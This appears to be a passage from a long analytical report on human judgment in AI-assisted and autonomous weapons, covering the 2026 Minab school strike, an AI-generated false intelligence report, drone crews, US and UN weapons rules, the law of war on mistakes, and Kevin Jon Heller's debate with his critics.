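On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to an American strike with two cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An NPR story carried by The Public's Radio gave a higher count of at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175.

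The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Washington Post (2026) dated the separate entrances to about the same period and found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website. Anyone who looked the building up would have had a good chance of learning that it was a school.

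In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. The inquiry reportedly found that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people told Reuters (2026) much the same. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error, according to the version of the New York Times story in the Oman Observer.

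Later reports gave software a larger role. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets. It supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm assessed the school before the strike. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts.

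The two accounts are compatible. An old label in a database is a human error, and a system that draws on the database will repeat the error faster than a person could. But a third account makes the case harder to describe as simple automation bias. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings included alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, people accepted the software's recommendation despite its alerts. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies.

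Nobody has said publicly who approved the target, what information that person had, or how long the decision took. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that was only his opinion. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human process. On present evidence, therefore, the missiles were not autonomous weapons. There is also no public count of other sites on that day's list with outdated records.

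The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the inquiry in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted it published. That month, an official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) found that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that it had hit the site of a school. By 23 October, the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no release date.

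### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. According to former officials cited in the article, the systems mostly did what their programmers intended, but the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

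At that volume, even a small error rate means many deaths. If, to take an invented figure, the records for one site in a hundred were out of date, 1,000 strikes in a day would hit ten wrong places, and 13,000 in a month would hit 130. A frightened rifleman can make a worse mistake in any single encounter, but he has far fewer encounters.

The pace does not explain the lack of checking. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to hurry, but the target in Minab was a building, and the Americans and Israelis chose the date of the attack. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a site with a recent satellite picture and search for its name online, 25 analysts could check a thousand sites in one 40-hour week. Real verification may take longer, and planners surely prepared more targets than they struck, but the American military had the means to do the work. If CNN's sources are right, officials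 had been told to do it and decided not to. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the reliance on old data a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of an attacker.

Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar pace in Gaza. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system misidentified as many as one person in ten. Some spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The army disputed this account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

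If the officers were right, the human check had almost no value. Most of the people whom Lavender wrongly marked were presumably men too, so a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would have missed nearly all the mistakes, even with twenty minutes to do it. Like the Patriot crews, a reviewer needs information from outside the machine, such as a recent picture of the school or a call to somebody who knows the targeted man.

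After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. A program that compared every record with recent images could well have identified the school, and fatigue would not affect it, however many sites it checked. But reviewing the same old records again would reveal nothing new, and the change would help little if staff already had alerts and dismissed them. The military has published no figures on whether mistakes have become rarer.

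### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN disclosed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

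An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Readers who knew that format had reason to assume that someone had done the usual work behind it.

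One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted. The military has not commented, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. The ship case supports her view, but it also shows people doing what defenders of human control expect of them. They found the mistake by going back to the material behind the finished report, since they could not have judged the cargo by studying the report more closely. They had time to do this because the ship was slow and was not threatening anyone. If the analyst's conclusion had gone straight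 to an automatic weapon, nobody would have had the chance to check it.

The published accounts do not explain why the officials looked again. The reason matters because a routine check would probably catch the next such report, whereas a doubt that arose by chance might not.

### What distance takes away

Drone crews have the longest experience of killing from a safe distance. Wayne Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues surveyed 1,084 crew members for a study published in 2014. Of these, 4.3 per cent had symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent in studies of troops returning from deployment. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had a higher rate of mental health problems, but the difference disappeared when Otto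 and Webber adjusted for age, past deployments and similar factors. Pilots in both groups may have avoided doctors for fear of damaging their careers.

These crews are still under strain. In Air Force surveys they complain mostly of long hours, rotating shifts and too few colleagues, all of which can lead to chronic tiredness. Some also watch a man with his family for weeks before they kill him, and then watch relatives collect the body, which a bomber crew never sees. That might make a crew more reluctant to fire, or harden it. None of these studies measured how well the crews told civilians from fighters, so they can't show which effect it has.

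One of the clearest failures of this kind came from a drone crew in Nevada, far from the fighting, whose reports led to the 2010 helicopter attack in Uruzgan. Analysts elsewhere had mentioned children in the vehicles, but the crew played this down. The helicopter pilots, who were much closer, broke off the attack. The Army's investigator called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional.

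Moving the decision away from the fighting therefore removes fear for one's own life, along with heat, heavy loads and exertion. This helps because a crew that cannot be hit can wait without endangering itself. Sleep loss may stay the same or get worse, since headquarters staff in the Californian exercise slept much less than the riflemen. Headquarters staff can also feel grief and anger, as they may have after the bombing at Kabul airport.

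Expectations have more influence at a distance because there is less to contradict them. Everyone may be looking at the same video or database, so they can all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation. An army that risks few of its own people in each strike can also order many more strikes. Good information could make up for this, but it has to come from a source other than the video or database everyone is already using. A soldier at a checkpoint who is unsure about a driver can shout at him to stop and get out, but the people who watched Ahmadi for eight hours had no practical way to ask him what was in the containers.

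## What weapons rules ask of the human who decides

As far as anyone has shown, humans approved both the missile that killed Zemari Ahmadi and the strike on the school in Minab, so a rule that only required a human decision would have changed neither. The rules that governments have written or are negotiating for autonomous weapons require more than that, but they cover the weapon in far more detail than the condition of the person who uses it.

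### The American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09*, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. They added that judgment does not require manual control, since people also exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

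A commander can therefore exercise all the required judgment at a desk, hours before the weapon finds a target. Kevin Jon Heller's proposal, meaningful human certification, would also put the human decision before the attack. Fear of being shot does not distort a decision made at a desk, but an outdated label in a database still can.

Several of the directive's provisions do help the people involved. Operators must have training, and the controls must make sense to them. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or prompt for further instructions. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the directive sets no limit on how long an operator may have been awake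 or how many targets he may handle in an hour. Its main purpose is to prevent weapons from attacking things their operators did not intend, whereas the crew of the Vincennes hit the aircraft they were aiming at.

Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive this review for urgent military need, and noted that no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. Supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review. The operators of these weapons, like the Patriot crews, have the least time to think.

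A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In late July, the law and policy site Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

A dispute over who may restrict these weapons has reached the courts. The AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a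 parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The case concerns a supplier's power to set conditions, so it won't settle how much human judgment a weapon needs. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so it alone could not have given Anthropic the assurances it wanted.

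### Awareness, time and a way to stop

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36. In 2013 Moyes called for adequate information about the context of each attack, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people involved. Roff reports that he privately called it a political concept, meant to bring governments to the negotiating table. She thinks the phrase refers to rules and processes, since nobody has physical control of an arrow once it has left the bow. She also thinks it means much the same as the American phrase.

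The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers whose founders include Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, asks much more of the individual. It sets three conditions:

1. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area, and able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
2. He must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may harm.
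3. He must have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

The first condition fails when people are mentally overloaded or short of sleep. Captain Rogers was occupied with gunboats while the airliner climbed, and the artillery teams stopped updating their map after about a day awake. The second fails when a missile is a minute away, or when an army makes its own staff work too fast, as with the officers who said they spent twenty seconds on each name from Lavender. The third fails when a command does not get through. Two soldiers did not hear the order to spare Yotam Haim over the noise of a tank, and an enemy can prevent an operator from recalling a drone by jamming the radio link.

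The requirement that the person take an active mental part in the decision comes closest to a rule about their fitness to decide, and someone dropping into microsleeps plainly fails it. But the conditions include no fitness test, maximum workload or minimum time.

It is also unclear whether meeting these conditions would be enough. The people who tracked Ahmadi watched him on live video for eight hours, and could presumably have called off the strike at any point before the launch. The committee could answer that the people watching were not *fully* aware of the target area, because they did not know who he was. But so strict a reading would also rule out many of the strikes that human crews carry out now, and armies are unlikely to accept it.

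### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what the rest want.

Their draft became weaker as they worked on it. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 included a ban on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By the time of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025 from the group of government experts running the talks, such judgment and control was only "needed" to ensure compliance with the law. States "should" ensure it through various measures:

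- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time
- a human assessment of the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- training, and displays that people can understand
- steps to prevent automation bias "as much as possible"

The last item at least addresses possible human failure, though the draft leaves the method to each state. It contains nothing on fatigue or workload.

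The experts argued over these paragraphs again in their final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. He said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. He was using the limits of the human mind as a reason to ask less of the person. His point about speed is sound for incoming missiles, and the Patriot crews had little more time than that, but it does not justify dropping supervision of a weapon that searches for people or vehicles over several hours.

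The ICRC's delegate took a middle position. In the delegate's view, the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not always to control the weapon directly. The ICRC therefore wanted to rule out the weapons that are hardest to control and impose at least the listed limits on all the others. It also wanted to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house is a military target only while fighters are using it, so a weapon that attacks houses depends much more on somebody's judgment being correct and current.

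Limiting autonomous weapons to military targets, together with the ICRC's proposed ban on those that target people, would rule out their use in the toy-gun scene. The frightened recruit would still have to decide whether to shoot. The limit also depends on identifying targets correctly, and identification failed in the Patriot shootings.

| Requirement | What can defeat it in combat | What the text provides |
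|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (American directive) | False information that commander and operator share | Training and clear controls; no limit on hours or workload |
| Awareness, time to deliberate and means to stop (Robot Arms Control committee) | Overload, lost sleep, a close threat, noise or jamming | "Sufficient" time without a figure; nothing on fatigue |
| Control over a weapon's effects (ICRC) | Civilians who arrive after the launch; a wrong identification | Limits on target, time, area and scale |
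| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (UN draft of December 2025) | Haste, exhaustion and trust in the machine's answer | Training and steps against automation bias; nothing on fatigue or workload |

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after the key phrase had been changed to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate had argued that the older wording could suggest continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms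 of control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement at the treaty conference that ended on 21 November. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting such an agreement or open to one. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the outcome. For at least two more years, the only binding international rules for the person who decides whether to use an autonomous weapon will be those that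 already apply to every other weapon.

### How the law of war treats mistakes

The rules are written for fallible people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A patrol under fire can do very little checking, while a planner who chooses the date of an attack can do a great deal, so the duty is most demanding for people under the least immediate pressure.

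Courts judge a commander by what he knew, or could reasonably have found out, when he acted. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in the winter of 1944. He had the province of Finnmark burned and its people removed, to deny shelter to the Soviet troops he expected to pursue him. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because he could honestly have believed at the time that the destruction was necessary.

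An honest mistake of fact can defeat a criminal charge. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. A soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter lacks that intention, perhaps even if he was careless. National law is often stricter. For many offences, American courts-martial require the mistake to be reasonable as well as honest.

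These doctrines fit the Vincennes better than they fit the Dutch police officers with the air cannon. Rogers had a belief about the aircraft, and a court could have asked whether it was reasonable. Many of the officers said they had fired at the first glimpse of a person, and it is harder to say whether someone who does that has made a mistake about a fact or has fired without waiting to learn the facts.

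### Whether stress excuses

Stress rarely excuses a killing by itself. Courts consider danger and haste when deciding what was reasonable, but they do not generally lower the standard to what an exhausted person would have done. The Rome Statute allows a full defence based on mental state only if a mental disease or defect destroyed the person's capacity to understand or control their conduct, which is far more than ordinary fear or tiredness does.

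Combat stress can reduce a soldier's blame for an unlawful killing. In September 2011 Alexander Blackman, a British marine sergeant near the end of a hard tour in Helmand, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner. A court martial convicted him of murder. In 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility and sentenced him to seven years. Psychiatrists had testified that he had been suffering from an adjustment disorder, a recognised reaction to severe stress. The judges accepted that the disorder had impaired his judgment and self-control but still held him responsible for the killing.

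The law can be even harder on someone who obeys out of terror. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, at first refused to shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995, and gave in when his superiors threatened to kill him too. In 1997 the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held by three to two that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce his sentence. He eventually received five years. (The Rome Statute, adopted the next year, leaves more room for the defence.)

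Courts decide these cases after somebody has died. The prospect of a trial may stop a man from shooting a prisoner, but it can't deter him from a mistake he doesn't know he is making. Said found that the Kabul strike, which wrongly killed ten people, broke no law. So the law's tolerance of honest mistakes isn't evidence that human judgment is a reliable safeguard. If anything, it suggests that the drafters expected that judgment to fail fairly often. The law does make someone answer for the decision, as the ICRC wants.

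There is also a good argument, though not settled law, that a commander should treat his own soldiers' exhaustion as a known hazard. If he could rest the soldiers at a checkpoint and doesn't, he has failed to take a feasible precaution, however a court later judges the soldier who fired.

### Rules that do not rely on calm

Some rules, including the limits in the UN draft, protect judgment by reducing how much of it anyone needs in the moment. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in twenty of a weapon's attacks would be wrongful. A weapon that must stop after four attacks would make 0.2 wrongful ones on average before a person looks again, while one that can make 200 would make ten. Such a limit does not make any single attack more accurate, and it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a single mistake killed them. According to the United Nations transcript of the Geneva debate,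 the ICRC asked to restore the limit on the number of attacks, which a late draft had dropped. The ICRC said that such limits reflect how armies already use their weapons, but there seem to be no trials that compare civilian harm with and without them.

Requiring two people to approve an attack has a mixed record. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, where the air was foul and very hot. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, the captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a second senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other Soviet submariners have disputed how close the captain came to firing. If Orlov was right, a second person can be a safeguard even under the same fear, heat and exhaustion as the first. But Adelman's pairs of Patriot officers were as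 easily swayed by the order in which they received information as officers working alone. In hospitals, two nurses often check a dose of medicine, but when Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), they found too little evidence that the second check reduces errors.

Rest rules have a firmer basis, because lost sleep impairs attention, but armed forces find them hard to keep. After two collisions killed 17 American sailors in 2017, the US Navy told ships to give their crews more regular sleep. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2021 that only 14 per cent of officers in the surface fleet were getting seven hours of sleep a day. The evidence from hospitals is mixed. In a 2004 trial in intensive care, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors made 36 per cent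 more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with shorter shifts. But in the group's larger trial in six children's units, published in 2020, doctors on the shorter shifts made more errors, apparently because each of them had more patients. An army that shortens its watches without adding people could likewise overload the people it is trying to rest.

The most encouraging evidence supports rules that make not firing the default. In 1972 the New York police restricted the situations in which officers could shoot. James Fyfe, a former New York officer, reported in *Administrative Interventions on Police Shooting Discretion* (1979) that the number of officers who fired in an average week fell by about 30 per cent, and that officer injuries did not rise. The study had no comparison city, and soldiers, unlike police, may lawfully attack enemies on sight. Still,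 the rule changed what armed officers did in frightening situations without making them calmer.

Air defence units already have default firing rules that a commander can set in advance. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only on a direct order or in self-defence. Moving from free to tight means that crews may no longer fire at an aircraft just because they cannot identify it. They may still fire in self-defence, however, and both the captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves.

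## The published exchange between Kevin Jon Heller and his critics

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would keep a person in charge of each attack. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Kevin Jon Heller rejects both this requirement and a ban on the weapons. The journal has since published two replies and a rejoinder from Heller. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, wrote one reply, and Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, wrote the other. Schwarz and Renic belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose conditions for human control Heller criticizes. The four are on friendly terms, and each side concedes some points.

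### The argument in five steps

Heller reasons roughly as follows:

1. Critics who say that machines will never obey the law of war as well as soldiers do have an idealised soldier in mind. He sees accurately, thinks clearly, controls his emotions and does what he has decided to do.
2. Real soldiers fall far short of this. In combat they rely on quick intuition, which is prone to bias, and they are tired, overloaded, frightened and angry.
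3. Training cannot remove these faults, least of all during a fight.
4. A person who supervises a weapon during an attack has the same faults and some others besides. He may trust the machine too much or too little, and he cannot watch a screen for hours and then make a good decision in seconds.
5. The right test is therefore a comparison. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers.

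The first four steps are about people. Even if they are all true, nobody can apply the test in the fifth step without knowing how well the machine performs. Much of the exchange is about whether anyone knows this.

### Whether the critics need an ideal soldier

Schwarz and Renic reject the first step of Heller's argument. They say they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on people in war being "intrinsically, or even mostly good". In their view, flawed people wrote the law of war for other flawed people, and a machine does not fit into it because it cannot understand what it means to take a life. They also accuse Heller of describing soldiers as if they were faulty equipment, and write that his pages on correcting human bias could briefly be mistaken for a discussion of a robot.

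Heller's critics are right that an objection based on dignity does not assume an idealised soldier. But Robert Sparrow's claim that people have a powerful capacity to read one another's intentions is about human performance, as is the Human Rights Watch scene with the toy guns. Both require a soldier who reads people fairly well under fire, though not a perfect one. Heller can drop the word "idealised" and still ask Sparrow and Human Rights Watch for evidence that soldiers can do this.

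The dispute over training is easier to test. Schwarz and Renic complain that Heller treats the soldier as "not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". Heller relies mainly on two reviews that are pessimistic about training, one for Canada's defence department in 2009 and one for the US Army in 2015. Warning people about biases does not reliably help. Asking them to consider the opposite of what they are about to do takes time that a soldier in a firefight does not have. Lessons in statistics improve performance on simple tasks, but researchers had not properly tested them on complicated, unfamiliar ones. People who try to suppress an emotion remember less and may end up feeling it more strongly.

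In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller points out that neither reply offers evidence that bias can be trained away. Some evidence does exist. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias, some before and some after they worked on a business case modelled on the Challenger space shuttle launch. Those trained beforehand were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis, though nobody had told them that the case was a test of the training. The result is encouraging for analysts who have hours to watch a car, but it is much weaker evidence about a soldier who has one second to decide and thinks he is about to die.

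Heller does see promise in one remedy for emotion, changing the setting in which people choose, as a cafeteria does by putting the healthy food first. He rejects it for soldiers because, he argues, armies do not choose the settings their soldiers meet in combat. But armies control much about those settings. Commanders decide how long a soldier at a checkpoint has been awake and whether his default is to hold fire, and planners in Afghanistan deliberately left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Such measures limit the harm that biases do without removing them. So even if the third step is true, armies can still raise the standard that a machine has to meet.

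### The case for the machine

The accuracy figures in Heller's 2023 article come from companies. In an argument about recognising uniforms, he cites a figure of 94.78 per cent from a Chinese firm whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories. Schwarz and Renic found that his figure of nearly 95 per cent for spotting guns comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither is a military product, and neither setting involves people wearing camouflage or taking cover.

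Schwarz and Renic expect worse results in war for several reasons. Developers often train these systems on small or artificial datasets. Bad weather and poor light degrade camera images, people differ in how they move, and there is too little footage of real violence to train software to recognise it. Citing the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, they want people to judge autonomous weapons by what the weapons have done so far. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith".

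Heller accepts much of this, agreeing that corporate claims deserve strong scepticism and that states must not leave the legal review of weapons to the firms that sell them. He says his own view is a prediction that could turn out to be false, and that he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if it does. But he argues that the objection about data also applies to soldiers, since no army can rehearse every situation they may meet. He says a machine can train in far more situations because it doesn't need food, sleep or leave. He adds that no exercise can give soldiers a real fear of death, while a machine's training can be realistic without it.

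That last point is a good one, but practice for a machine has to be realistic in other ways, with dust, smoke and an enemy who studies the weapon and tries to fool it. Also, if one soldier mistakes sickles for rifles, the next may not, but every copy of the same software will probably make the same mistake until somebody notices and corrects it.

Heller also concedes in the rejoinder that in dense urban fighting the day when machines match soldiers "may be decades from now – and perhaps never". In 2023 he wrote that better aim would eventually give autonomous weapons "a significant advantage over human soldiers" in close urban combat. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because the earlier one was about proportionality and the later one is about obeying the law in general. But the concession covers, or nearly covers, the toy-gun scene, the checkpoint and the street in Shejaiya,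 which are all close encounters. He expects machines to do better much sooner in the air and at sea. Those settings have fewer civilians, but the Patriot's software misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles in air defence.

### Benchmarks and legal judgment

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller wants. States have not agreed on how many errors a weapon may make before it counts as indiscriminate. Armies keep their data secret, and statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target are missing. Research on medicine suggests that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from doctors. A machine's score on one sample of situations may not predict well how it will perform in the next war.

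Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but replies that psychologists have still shown how likely soldiers are to make mistakes in combat, and that there are extensive figures on how well soldiers shoot. In one American study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, a quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets.

The reply is not good enough. Marksmanship figures measure how often soldiers hit what they aim at, which matters to bystanders, but not how often they aim at the wrong person. The experiments on decisions do measure that, but their results range from almost no wrongful shots among German police cadets to 48 per cent among mentally tired American infantrymen, so no single result can be treated as the human error rate in war.

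Yet this helps Heller's critics less than it might seem, because he also says that the burden of proof is always on the state that wants to use the weapon. Without a benchmark, the state cannot show that its weapon meets one. Read strictly, Heller's test would forbid many of the weapons his article appears to welcome, at least until armies test soldiers and machines in the same situations and publish the results.

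Heller argues that his critics either think machines will never do as well as soldiers, in which case evidence could change their minds, or reject the comparison altogether. If they reject it, he argues, they must be willing to oppose autonomous weapons even where such weapons would kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic come close to accepting that position when they describe the gap between human and machine as unbridgeable. Bo calls the comparison problematic in principle, but most of her reasons are practical.

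Her principled reason is that the law requires more than classifying people and objects. She quotes the lawyer Taylor Woodcock, who thinks that asking whether AI can comply better "erroneously equates the output of algorithms with human judgment". Heller answers that the law of war mostly depends on what anyone can see, such as a uniform. A man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller argues that if the rules required soldiers to read minds, soldiers would break them far more often.

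Heller has the stronger argument on surrender. The law protects anyone who clearly shows that he is giving up, even if the soldiers facing him suspect a trick, and they may fire only if he does something hostile. The three hostages in Shejaiya had a white flag, but the soldiers' knowledge of Hamas's tricks made it less convincing, and such knowledge is the kind of context that critics value. A machine that recognised the flag and applied the rule would have done better. Proportionality is harder to judge because nothing visible marks the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Heller admits that this would be hard for machines and says that soldiers are no better at it. He may be right, but the difficulty of the task for both does not show that they do it equally well.

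### Certification before the battle

Heller wants people to make two decisions in advance, after which nobody has to approve each attack. They select a lawful target, or a group or class of targets, and they establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Heller takes this idea, called meaningful human certification, from Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, who set it out in 2019.

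The people who program and launch a weapon have an advantage over its supervisors because they can work before the battle, when they are rested and can argue with one another and review how the weapon performed last time. Supervisors have to decide during the fighting, and Heller expects them to become useless anyway as weapons grow faster and attack in swarms.

Certification would take a lot of testing. A weapon that wrongly attacked somebody in one encounter out of every 100 would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of getting through 300 independent test encounters without a wrongful attack. Testers would therefore need roughly 300 encounters without a wrongful attack to be fairly confident that the weapon's true rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be fairly confident that it is below one in 1,000. An army could put a machine through that many encounters, but it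 could hardly do so with a platoon. The result would hold only for situations like those tested, which is Bo's objection again. For example, a certificate based on tests at an empty border in winter would not cover a market town in summer.

Calm and time don't guarantee a good decision either. One of Heller's own examples of bias is an American attack that killed dozens of civilians in 2015 at a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The military had assumed that the building was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby base had them too, although arches are common in that region. That mistake doesn't require fear, and planners could make it just as easily at a desk a month in advance. The outdated record that listed the Minab school as a naval building went uncorrected for years in peacetime.

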